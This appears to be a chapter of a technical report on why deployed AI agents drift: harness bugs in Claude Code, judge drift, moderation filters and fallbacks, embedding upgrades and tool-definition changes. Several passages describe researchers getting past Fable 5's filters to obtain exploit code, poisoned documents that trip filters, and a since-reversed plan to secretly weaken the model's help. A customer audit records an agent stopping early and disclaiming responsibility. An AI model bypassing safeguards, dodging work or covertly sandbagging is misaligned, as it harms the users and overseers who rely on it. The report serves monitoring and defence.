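| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

The changes affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, so an operator that had built its agent with the SDK could have been running a faulty harness it didn't write. The changes did not affect Anthropic's API, so an operator that called the model from its own harness would have avoided them.

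The first change was a deliberate one to effort, a setting that the harness sends with each request to control how much the model reasons before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster, so the company made it the default and told users in a dialog box. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a more visible effort selector, but most people stayed on medium. It then reversed the decision and set an even higher default for the new Opus 4.7. Although Anthropic had announced the change to medium, one user wrote on Hacker News that he learned of it only after the quality of his output "nosedived".

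The second change was meant to save money and time when users returned to an old session. Anthropic caches the text of recent requests so that the next request in the same conversation is cheaper and faster to process. The cache expires after a period of inactivity, and the model then has to process the whole conversation again. To shorten that request, engineers meant the harness to drop Claude's older reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the harness kept doing this on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block of reasoning.

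Claude could still see what it had done but gradually lost the record of why. If a user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning for the current task disappeared. The constant deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. In tests by Liu and colleagues, small reasoning models scored about 2–5% higher on multi-turn tasks when the harness kept their earlier reasoning.

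The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and Anthropic's own daily use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle. An unrelated change to how the product displays reasoning also hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. When it later gave its review tool the faulty code and the related code repositories, the tool found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6.

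Some customers normally work by returning to idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case. Willison (2026), in his own post titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 sessions he had left open and estimated that he writes more prompts in such sessions than in new ones.

The third change added one instruction to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so Anthropic told it to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. Anthropic released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April, so anyone who started using the model that day got a new model and a new prompt at once. Users who stayed on Opus 4.6 also got the instruction, although Anthropic had written it for Opus 4.7.

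To users, the three faults looked like one vague decline. The first two overlapped for almost two weeks, and for six days in April none was active. Users who had chosen high effort themselves avoided the first fault, and users who never left a session idle avoided the second. Someone affected by both would still have had a forgetful agent on 8 April, after the first was fixed, and might have concluded that the fix had failed. Anthropic began to investigate in early March but couldn't at first distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. The serving faults of August 2025 had confused its engineers in much the same way.

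### Removing prompt lines one at a time

Anthropic found the third fault by ablation, which means removing lines from the system prompt and measuring the effect of each. For a prompt of 40 lines, a team runs its tests once with the full prompt and once with each line removed, for a total of 41 runs per model. If the score rises without a line, that line was probably lowering it. Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations than it had before the release, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the length limits in the 20 April release.

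A 3% drop calls for some caution because it's about as large as the differences Liu and colleagues got from changing only the random seed. A team that tests many lines on many evaluations will also find a few such drops by chance, and Anthropic doesn't report how many comparisons it ran or how much its scores normally vary. But the same drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Removing a line about brevity also has little downside, so it was sensible to act on moderate evidence.

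The method is also poor at finding harmful combinations of lines. Anthropic says the length limits hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes". If two lines both require short answers, removing either one leaves the other in place, and the test may show no effect. Checking every pair in a 40-line prompt would take another 780 runs.

Claude Code may have had such a line. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites a Reddit user who still found brevity instructions in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The wording the user quotes, "short and concise", does not match the numerical limits, so it may come from a different instruction that Anthropic never promised to remove.

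Anthropic has since committed to testing every edit to the Claude Code prompt on each model separately, and to using lines written for a specific model only with that model.

### What one customer's logs showed

Before Anthropic published its explanation, a customer tried to measure the decline. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified Stella Laurenzo as the person behind the GitHub complaint. Laurenzo posted an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions from 30 January to 1 April 2026, containing 234,760 tool calls. The logs came from the developer Ben Vanik, who also published the text of the analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it from his data.

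The most useful measure is how many files the agent read for each edit. A careful programmer reads the surrounding code before changing it. The agent averaged 6.6 reads per edit up to 12 February, 2.8 over the following weeks and 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Vanik's interruptions of the agent also rose, from 0.9 to 5.9 per thousand tool calls.

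Another headline figure is much weaker evidence. A script that caught the agent trying to stop early or disclaim responsibility fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But Vanik built the script in response to this behaviour, and the text benvanik published says the script had been unnecessary earlier. If it was not running in February, its count of zero for that month does not show how the agent behaved then.

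Most of the fall in reads per edit happened before the first of Anthropic's three changes, although InfoQ says that the symptoms in the audit "align closely" with those causes. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change. Only the lower default effort could have contributed to the figures for 8 to 23 March, because the caching fault came later and the logs end before the length limits arrived.

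According to the audit, the February decline came from a cut in Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic then concealed by hiding the reasoning text. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that hiding the text affects only what users see. But he named an earlier change that might matter. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code adopted adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason. That date fits the decline better than anything in Anthropic's later postmortem, which doesn't list adaptive thinking as a cause. When bcherny examined another user's sessions, every request was set to high effort, yet the model had not reasoned at all in the turns where it invented facts. He took this as a sign that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns.

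Even this explanation may not fit Vanik's sessions. In the discussion where bcherny replied, Vanik wrote that he had set effort to the maximum and turned adaptive thinking off. If those settings were in place throughout, neither change explains his results. The postmortem does not support his own theory that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to load, and Anthropic denies that it ever intentionally degrades its models.

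Vanik's workload also changed during this period. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project, and by early March he was running five to ten or more across ten projects. The new work may have needed a different amount of reading. The baseline is also short and spans the launch of a new model. The audit is therefore good evidence that the agent's behaviour changed in his projects, but only weak evidence of the cause. An operator can still compute reads per edit from its own logs, without the provider's help.

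### Broken formats

Some prompt edits cause an abrupt failure instead of a gradual decline, especially when another program has to read the agent's output. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* (ICLR 2026 workshop), Zhu studied edits that change a prompt's wording, order, markers or emphasis but not its task. The models had to answer in three sections. When the prompt stated this requirement explicitly, the format was broken in 8 of 48 gradings. When the prompt only implied it, the format was broken in 34 of 48, and the average quality score fell from 7.69 to 2.75 out of 10.

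Someone editing the template could easily think the explicit reminder was redundant, but removing it could break every downstream program that expects three sections. Larger edits did not consistently cause more damage, though, and some altered prompts preserved the format better than the original.

Those gradings came from other language models acting as judges, and Zhu also tested the effect of changing the judge's prompt. A ChatGPT judge graded the same eight saved answers from Google's Gemini with three versions of its instructions. With the first version, all eight had a broken format and the average score was 0. With the second, none was broken and the average was 8. With the third, the average was a perfect 10, though only the judge's prompt had changed.

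Eight answers are a small sample, but this result also casts doubt on the first result. The first version of the judge's prompt probably produced the count of 34 broken formats, and if so, a later version would have passed at least eight of them. An operator can avoid this problem by checking the format with ordinary code, which applies the same rule every time.

### When the judge drifts

Many companies use a language model as a judge to score their agents' work, because ordinary code can't decide whether a reply was polite or a refund fair. If the shop's team tells its judge to be stricter about policy, the agent's scores will fall suddenly even though the agent hasn't changed. The judge's provider can cause the same drop by updating the model. For this reason, *MOSS* (2026), a system for monitoring search and recommendation services, records the judge's identity with each run. In its tests,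 a change to the prompt or response format shifted one judge's accuracy measure by roughly 0.04 and made two other judges materially worse.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell the two apart. The operator has people grade a fixed set of examples, called anchors, and regularly has the current judge grade the same set. Because the examples and the human grades never change, any change in the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones must come from the judge.

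The difficulty is deciding when a gap has moved enough to justify an alarm. A common practice is to run a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate each time a new grade arrives. But that rate applies to a single test, and repeating the test makes a false alarm much more likely. In Li's experiments, this practice raised false alarms in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

Li instead keeps a running score, W, that starts at 1. Each new grade multiplies it by a number above 1 if the gap has moved in the suspected direction, and below 1 if it has moved the other way. If the judge hasn't changed, W does not grow on average, and

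Pr[W ever reaches 1/α] ≤ α

With α at 0.05, the operator raises an alarm when W reaches 20. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 5%, no matter how often the operator checks W. Li divides this 5% among the qualities that the judge grades.

A second score of this kind tracks the agent's ordinary work. If the anchors trigger an alarm before the agent's score does, or within a set number of items afterwards, the method attributes the change to the judge. If only the agent's score triggers an alarm, the method attributes the change to the agent. When Li replaced one Gemini judge with another, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. With a stricter judge prompt, it was right in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 240 on another.

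The rule misses a change in the agent when the judge changes at the same time. If the shop's agent gets worse in the same week that the judge's provider updates its model, the method attributes the change in scores to the judge alone. The team then has to regrade the recent conversations with a judge it trusts before it can say that the agent is fine.

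## Changes to moderation filters and fallback models

An agent's behaviour can also change when the provider adjusts the moderation layer, even if the model, prompt and harness stay the same. This layer controls which requests reach the model and which answers come back, and the provider can adjust it without changing the model's name.

### From a score to an outcome

A typical filter is a classifier, a small model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system intervenes. Some filters work in stages. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 has a probe that checks the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on every request and sends anything it flags to a second check.

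Some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones, so a filter will make mistakes at any threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that are probably benign, which it calls a "safety margin". A provider can also retrain the classifier, which changes the scores themselves and may reduce both kinds of mistake.

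The effect the shop sees depends on what the system does next. If it blocks the request, the customer may get no answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a request is blocked before any output, Anthropic's API returns a successful response with empty content and the stop reason "refusal". A harness that checks only for errors may treat this as a finished turn and send the customer a blank message.

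A filter that rewrites text might mask an order number because it resembles a card number. The lookup would fail, and the engineers would probably suspect the order tool. If the system inserts a reminder into the prompt, the agent may become more cautious or mention an instruction that nobody at the shop wrote, which can look like prompt injection. If the system sends the request to another model, the reply looks normal, but a model the shop may never have tested makes the refund decision.

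### Small error rates in long tasks

Every step of an agent's task is another opportunity for a false block. If a filter wrongly blocks a share p of steps, and the steps are independent, the calculation used earlier for misrouted calls gives the share of n-step tasks that hit at least one block:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a moderation filter blocks 0.2% of harmless steps, about 9.5% of 50-step tasks are blocked at least once. Suppose the provider lowers the filter's threshold slightly and the rate rises to 1%. The filter still lets 99% of harmless steps through, but about 39.5% of the tasks are now blocked at least once. If a block ends the task, the completion rate suddenly drops from about 90% to 60%, and the model seems to have become much less capable.

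Shorter tasks are affected less. For the shop, where each conversation takes ten calls, the same change would raise the share of blocked conversations from 2.0% to 9.6%, or from about 40 a day to about 190.

In practice, blocks are not independent. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns developers that resending a refused request only produces another refusal, because the offending text is still in the conversation. Blocks are therefore concentrated in fewer tasks than the formula predicts, as misrouted requests were under sticky routing.

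The rate can also rise during a task. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks review everything the model reads, including files, memory and web search results. An agent 40 steps into a job has usually collected much more text that could set off a filter than it had at the start.

### What Anthropic switched in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5 but stricter filters. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a few vetted partners. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the apps passed it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user which model had answered. This handover is called a fallback.

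The dispute was mainly about a fourth filter, for requests to help develop frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure or designing AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording of Anthropic's safety report, under which Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective on these requests rather than hand them to another model. It would do this by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activations or fine-tuning a small number of weights. Users would not be told, whereas the announced switches to Opus 4.8 were visible. The launch-day guide by Bricken and colleagues lists refusal categories for cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, but none for frontier model development.

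Anthropic estimated that the hidden measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the measure would affect roughly 30% of their requests, or a smaller share if they sent more.

Fortune (2026) reported critics' objection that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* says that the visible filters are frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and calls the frontier-development safeguards the damaging part. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, attacked the restriction itself. He argued in a post, quoted in a follow-up by Fortune (2026), that the lab with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access.

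Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 gives the safety reason for the filter. The company fears that its model could speed up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, but it is uncertain how severe this risk is. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a filter would stop the developers most willing to break those terms.

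Anthropic had a separate reason for hiding the filter, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible filter, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target a hidden filter more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. The company has since called the decision to hide it "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

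It announced the reversal on 10 June, one day after the launch, and revised the system card on 11 June. Flagged requests about frontier development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 in the apps, and the API would give a reason for a refusal. The restriction remained, so the change addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's.

Hiding a filter can help against attackers, because an attacker who sees every block can keep rewording a request until it passes. But it also prevents honest customers from seeing when the filter has acted on their requests. If a team's training code had got worse on the day of the launch, its engineers could not have known whether the cause was the filter, a serving fault or sabotage.

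### What a handover leaves in the logs

API customers have to request fallback. Without it, a flagged request ends in a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a session in its Managed Agents service then goes idle, so a job left running overnight may have stopped by morning.

When fallback is on, the response names the model that answered, and a marker shows where one model took over from another. For about an hour after a handover, the API tries to send later turns in that conversation straight to the fallback model. These turns can be harder to recognise because they carry no marker, as no model has declined them. The response still names the model that answered, and its usage record shows that a fallback model ran.

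Suppose the shop uses Fable 5 and sells weedkiller, and a customer asks how toxic it is to her dog. If the biology filter fires, Opus may answer that question and also decide on the refund she asks for next. The text that sets off the filter could also come from a safety sheet in the shop's index, in which case nothing the customer typed would explain the switch.

Usage records can also rule out a handover. Suppose the fallback model gives refunds in 20% of the conversations it handles, and the usual model in 4%. To raise the shop's overall refund rate to 9%, the fallback model would have to handle about 31% of conversations. If the records show that it handled 1%, something else caused the increase. This check fails if the shop logs only the model it requested, a mistake that Bricken and colleagues warn against.

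Three other details can make the behaviour seem erratic:

- If several agents work together, only the one that receives the refusal moves to the fallback model. The others stay on Fable 5.
- If the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has reached its rate limit, the API returns the refusal. The same request may therefore succeed at a quiet hour and fail at a busy one.
- If the operator chooses the "default" setting, Anthropic selects the fallback model and can change its choice. Biology requests in the apps, for example, first went to Opus 4.8 and later to Opus 5. The setting therefore works like an alias. An operator can instead list up to three fallback models that it has tested.

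### One model, several hosts

Abraham and Bucknall describe how Azure OpenAI applies filters by default. An operator who moves an agent there may therefore see refusals for the first time, even with the same model snapshot.

Hosts can also differ in how they handle a blocked request. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's own API could retry a flagged request on Opus 4.8, but Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry could not, so customers there had to build the retry into their own software. An agent might therefore get an answer through one host and an empty refusal through another, even though both applied the same filter.

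Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, records these refusals as "content_filter", according to the institute's *Fallbacks*. Someone who searches its logs for the stop reason "refusal" could miss them. Inspect also ignores the fallback setting on Bedrock, Vertex and Azure, though it gives a warning.

Filter updates don't reach every host at once either. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on its own apps and developer platform on 6 August 2026, with Bedrock, Vertex and Foundry to follow. Until then, the same question about a blood test could get an answer through Anthropic and a refusal on Bedrock, so a difference between hosts isn't enough to show that one of them serves a different model.

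### How attacks elsewhere tighten the filters

When a provider learns of a way around its filters, it usually has to protect all its customers at once, and the fix can change the behaviour of agents that nobody attacked.

On 12 June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's filters with certain prompts. The model then identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same, and it regarded the behaviour as routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

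Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A coding agent with no connection to Amazon's research could therefore work well in early June and stall in July under the same model name.

The blog Rentier Digital describes how this affected BridgeBench, a set of coding tests. After Fable 5 returned, its debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Of 12 TypeScript debugging tasks, nine went to Opus 4.8 and scored zero because Fable 5 had not finished them. The 25.9 can't be a plain average of those tasks on a 100-point scale, since nine zeros would cap it at 25. Because the score excludes anything Opus 4.8 got right, a customer with fallback might have noticed a much smaller decline. The account comes from a single blogger, but it is consistent with Anthropic's warning about debugging.

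Amazon's researchers were not adversaries, but a criminal's successful attack on another company could prompt the same response. If that response changes an agent's behaviour beyond its operator's limits, the change is a drift event, because nobody set out to change that agent. An adversary could also exploit the filter directly. Because the filter checks files and search results, a product review filled with text about malware might be enough to stop the shop's agent whenever it retrieves the review. That would be an attack, although each block would look like an ordinary false alarm.

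At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that its classifiers blocked before any output. By September 2026 it charged for these requests in biology, distillation and frontier development, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. An innocent customer whose agent keeps resending a blocked request in one of these categories now pays for each attempt.

Providers also loosen filters. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, so that it could release the model while it refined the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it on new data. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. An agent that answers health questions would have changed again in August, this time probably for the better, because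 Fable 5 now answered many questions that had gone to Opus.

A provider's report of fewer false positives does not guarantee fewer interruptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but also a wider safety margin for cybersecurity. The card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Harmless requests inside the margin don't count, because Anthropic blocks them on purpose. A security team's agent could therefore be blocked more often while the reported false positive rate falls. The team can find out by counting how many of its own harmless requests the filter blocks before and after each change.

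## Changes to retrieval indexes and tool definitions

The documents an agent retrieves and the descriptions of its tools can change while the model, the system prompt and the filters stay the same.

### From a document to the prompt

Before any customer writes in, software splits each document into passages, often a few paragraphs long. An embedding model, separate from the model that writes the replies, turns each passage into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers). Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors even if they share no words, as with "my parcel never came" and "lost in transit". The retrieval index stores these vectors along with the passages.

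When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector q. The search compares q with the vector d of each passage, commonly by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A nearest-neighbour search returns the passages with the highest scores.

Comparing a question with every vector takes too long in a large index, so most systems search only the most promising parts and accept that they will miss some passages. The misses can be very uneven. *Analyzing and Reducing Search Quality Differences in Vector Similarity Search* (2026) grouped stored vectors by their location and measured the share of true nearest neighbours that the search found. Under identical settings, the average was 99% for one group and 21% for another. If the shop monitors only the overall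 average, it could overlook a serious problem with refund questions.

Many systems then rerank the results by having a slower, more accurate model rescore the best 50 or so. A reranker can't recover a passage the first search missed. Finally, the harness copies the top few passages into the prompt, usually without the scores that would show the model which passages matched closely and which barely made the list.

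### Refreshing documents and resizing passages

Suppose the shop's 2024 policy allowed a refund for any late parcel on request, and the current policy requires the courier to confirm the loss first. The two documents use nearly the same words, so their vectors are close together and a small change can reverse their ranking.

This happens most simply when a refresh adds the new policy without deleting the old one. Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring the delay between a correction and the removal of the outdated vector, because both versions compete for a place in the prompt until then. New documents can also push out a correct one. If the shop imports 100 product pages that each include a paragraph on returns, those paragraphs may take all the top places. An attacker who plants a document exploits the same competition.

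Zhang and colleagues describe a hypothetical legal agent that has a worse version of this problem. Outdated case law replaces many of the current precedents in its index, and nobody tracks the index version or the refresh date. The agent therefore keeps citing invalid authorities, even though it may reason correctly from every case it reads.

They recommend an alert when a large share of the retrieved text, such as 80%, suddenly comes from new or unverified sources. That alert might not catch their own example, since old case law could come from the same trusted database as the current law. Checking the dates of the retrieved cases would be more likely to catch it.

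Changing the passage size can alter what the model receives even if every document is correct. Suppose the 2024 policy opens with the notice "Replaced on 1 March 2026" and gives the rule on late parcels three paragraphs later. An 800-word passage might contain both. If an engineer reduces the size to 200 words, the rule may end up in a passage of its own, with no sign that it has expired. That passage may also match a question about late parcels more closely than a long passage that also covers exchanges and gift cards.

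The harness may need adjusting too. If it still copies three passages into the prompt, those passages now total 600 words instead of 2,400 and may omit an exception stated elsewhere in the policy.

### Replacing the embedding model

Each embedding model represents meaning differently. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) warns that vectors from different models, or even different versions of one model, can't be mixed in one database. An upgrade therefore requires re-embedding every passage. *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair* (2026) points out that this can change every vector in the index even though none of the underlying objects has changed. An engineer who compares the documents from before and after the upgrade will find no difference.

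*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* describes frequent re-embedding as impractical because of its cost, and gives OpenAI's prices as $0.02 and $0.13 per million tokens for its small and large embedding models. At those prices, an operator with ten million tokens of documents would pay 20 cents or $1.30. But re-embedding hundreds of millions of documents takes days of computing on AI chips, according to Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *When the Bill Falls*. Large operators therefore have a reason to keep their old vectors for a while.

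One possible mistake is to embed new questions with the new model and use them to search vectors made by the old one. If the two models produce vectors of different lengths, the database will normally reject the search. If the lengths match, the search returns the usual number of passages, but many are wrong. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) measured the loss on three text collections of a million items each. Without any conversion between the two models' vectors, the search found 59–72% as many of the right items as it would have after full re-embedding. When the old model was of a much older type, it found 21%. The 59–72% range needs some caution because the older model's vectors have 384 numbers and the newer one's have 768, so the result depends on how the experiment made them comparable.

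Vejendla's remedy is an adapter, a small learned function that maps each new query vector into the old model's vector space. With it, the search found 95–99% of what it would have found after full re-embedding.

Zhao and colleagues argue that an adapter should instead be compared with the old model, because an operator who isn't ready to re-embed can keep using that model for questions as well. An adapter is worthwhile only if it beats the old model. They measured Recall@10, the share of a question's relevant passages that appear in the top ten results. In one typical upgrade, full re-embedding raised it from 0.834 to 0.881. The old model therefore had 94.7% of the new one's recall, while the best of five kinds of adapter reached only 64% of it. They compared adapters on 15 pairs of models, and an adapter beat the old model on only one pair, by at most 0.0044.

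The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look, partly because the tests differed. Vejendla used documents as the questions and counted a result as correct if the new model would have retrieved it. Zhao and colleagues used search questions and passages already judged relevant, which is closer to what the shop's agent does. At least one of their adapters also performed within Vejendla's range, recovering 98% of the new model's recall on a pair of code-search models, but the old model had 99.9%.

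Even a complete upgrade may achieve little. In the main comparison by Zhao and colleagues, twelve of the pairs were real upgrades, with gains in Recall@10 from 0.007 to 0.074. Replacing one model with another made almost no difference in two other pairs. The benefit can also depend on which questions people ask most. When Zhao and colleagues gave popular questions more weight, one of the small gains became a loss. A shop where most queries are the same few questions about parcels should therefore test those questions separately.

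All these figures measure what the search finds, not whether the agent's answer is right. Missing one of three passages that contain the same information may do no harm, but if the search misses the only current refund policy, the agent's answers about every late parcel could be affected.

### An index that is half old and half new

Another mistake can occur when an operator re-embeds the documents gradually, so that part of the index has old vectors and part has new ones. The system can embed each question with both models, search each part with the matching vector and merge the two lists by score. Each comparison is valid, but the merged order may be wrong because the two models may use different scales, and a score of 0.8 may be excellent for one and ordinary for the other.

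The invented scores below show how the shop's superseded policy could come to outrank the current one. The harness copies only the highest-scoring passage into the prompt.

| Stage | Current policy | Superseded policy | What the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 0.62 (old model) | 0.58 (old model) | Current policy |
| Halfway through | 0.62 (old model) | 0.81 (new model) | Superseded policy |
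| After the upgrade | 0.86 (new model) | 0.81 (new model) | Current policy |

The re-embedding job happens to start with the oldest files. Both embedding models rank the current policy above the old one, but halfway through the job the agent reads the old policy and refunds late parcels on request. The fault disappears when the job finishes. An engineer who investigates the next day will find a correct index and may suspect an intruder who has removed the evidence.

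Byun, Chang and Moon (2026), in *PoTAS*, observed this kind of mismatch in searches that match images with text. In two of their tests, the new model's best score was higher than the old model's for every question, so re-embedded items came first in the merged list whether or not they were relevant.

The damage is greatest at the start. If each question has one right document, a random share t of the documents has new vectors, and those always win, then

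share of questions with the right document first ≤ t

With 10% of the documents re-embedded, at most about 10% of questions can get the right first result, and this limit rises as re-embedding continues. Byun and colleagues measured a sharp initial drop followed by a slow recovery.

Earlier research had found that merging the lists worked well from the start. Byun and colleagues attribute this partly to the tests, which used similar models and questions with between 49 and 99 acceptable answers each, spread across both parts of the index. When they moved all the acceptable answers for a question into the same part, performance fell sharply in those tests too. The shop resembles this harder case because it has only one current refund policy. However, its documents are plain text, while these experiments used images and scanned or visual documents.

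Their solution rescales the new scores before merging. In its basic form, it matches the average and the spread of the highest scores from each part:

adjusted new score = a × new score + b

Here a is the spread of the top old scores divided by that of the top new ones, and b makes the averages equal. If the shop's top scores average 0.60 under the old model and 0.84 under the new one, with the same spread, then a is 1 and b is −0.24. The superseded policy's 0.81 becomes 0.57, so the current policy, at 0.62, ranks higher again. The full method also accounts for the size of each part and for differences between questions. On average, it did better than the old model throughout the changeover, and none of the other methods tested did.

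Another approach avoids comparing the two scales. The old index picks the best 50 candidates, and the new model embeds any it hasn't processed yet and scores them all. In the typical upgrade that Zhao and colleagues describe, this came within 0.0023 of the new model's recall once about a quarter of the collection had been re-embedded. However, it makes the customer wait an extra 31–187 milliseconds for 50 documents on the researchers' hardware, and longer if a background job is using the same chip.

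The standard method is to build a complete second index and then switch to it. The operator has to store both indexes for a while, but each search uses a single scale, and any change in the agent's behaviour should begin at the switch.

### How an agent gets and chooses its tools

An agent that uses the Model Context Protocol can fetch its tool definitions while it is running. According to Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, the part of the harness that connects to tool servers requests a list of tools from each server and registers them. The agent may therefore receive different definitions from the ones its engineers tested.

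The model chooses a tool by comparing the user's request with the descriptions in its prompt. A tool can affect the agent even if the model never calls it, because its description takes up space in the prompt. *What If Claude or ChatGPT Could Search Academic Databases For You* (Tay, 2026), a guide for university researchers, warns that too many unused servers can flood the model's context and may make its answers worse.

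The wording of a description also affects which tool the model chooses. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, a request and two tools, and required them to call exactly one. Some descriptions included uncheckable praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". Each test ran with the tools in both orders. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. Adding a checkable specification, such as the resolution of the forecast, raised the share about as much as a single superlative did.

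Praise could also lead a model to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. This never happened when the weaker tool covered the wrong region or language, but it did when the tool's numerical limit was too low. These are nano's results for four such tasks:

| Task | Limit of the weaker tool | Chose it without praise | Chose it with praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB | 50% | 80% |
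| Find 15 sources | 5 results | 8% | 68% |
| Book 40 attendees | 5 attendees | 5% | 35% |
| Email 120 people | 3 recipients | 0% | 20% |

Putting the limits in separate fields and removing the praise raised nano's correct choices on these tasks from 49% to 88%. Most of that gain came from removing the praise, since nano chose correctly 84% of the time when the descriptions were ordinary prose without praise.

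The order of the list mattered even more. When the two descriptions were identical, both models chose the first tool about 86% of the time. In an earlier, exploratory experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first tool only 21% of the time. If a server starts sorting its tools alphabetically, an agent's choices could therefore change even though the descriptions haven't, and which tools benefit could depend on the model.

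These experiments probably exaggerate the effect on the shop, because they used small models and forced a choice between two tools that often did the same job. If the shop has only one refund tool, praising that tool can't make the agent choose it over another. The order of the tools also made no difference to nano when a difference in coverage determined the choice. An agent that can choose among several search services or couriers is more exposed.

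### When the format is valid but the meaning has changed

Some tool changes cause immediate errors. If the maker of the refund tool renames the field "order_id" to "order_number" and the agent sends the old name, the tool should reject the request. The refund then fails with a logged error, so an engineer knows where to look.

A change of units can pass unnoticed. Suppose the refund tool used to take amounts in dollars and now takes them in cents. The agent sends 45 for a $45 order, and the customer receives 45 cents. A format check accepts the request because 45 is a valid number in either unit. If the order lookup switches to cents instead, it returns 4500 for the same order, and the agent may try to refund $4,500. A refund ceiling in the application's code would stop the $4,500 refund but not the 45-cent one.

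The model can learn about the new unit from an updated tool description if it gets the description in time. An agent that stores a copy of the tool list may still have the old description when the server switches to cents. The tool's developer may also change the code without updating the description. In both cases the model follows the instructions it was given, so testing the model won't reveal the fault.

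Even if the code and the description change together, a task already in progress can go wrong. *Updating AI Agents safely in production* (van Dongen and Guardiani, 2026) gives an invented example of an agent that checks payments for fraud. Its tool returns a risk score from 0 to 10, and a suspicious payment gets an 8. Before the model reads the result, engineers install a better version that scores from 0 to 100, with a correct new description. The agent resumes with the saved 8 and the new description, reads the score as 8 out of 100, and lets the payment through.

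Both versions work on their own, so testing them separately would not reveal the error. It affects only tasks that began before the update and finished after it. If each of the shop's 2,000 daily conversations lasts five minutes, about seven are in progress at any moment. But if each of the 80 daily refunds had to wait three days for a manager's approval, about 240 would be waiting when an update arrived.

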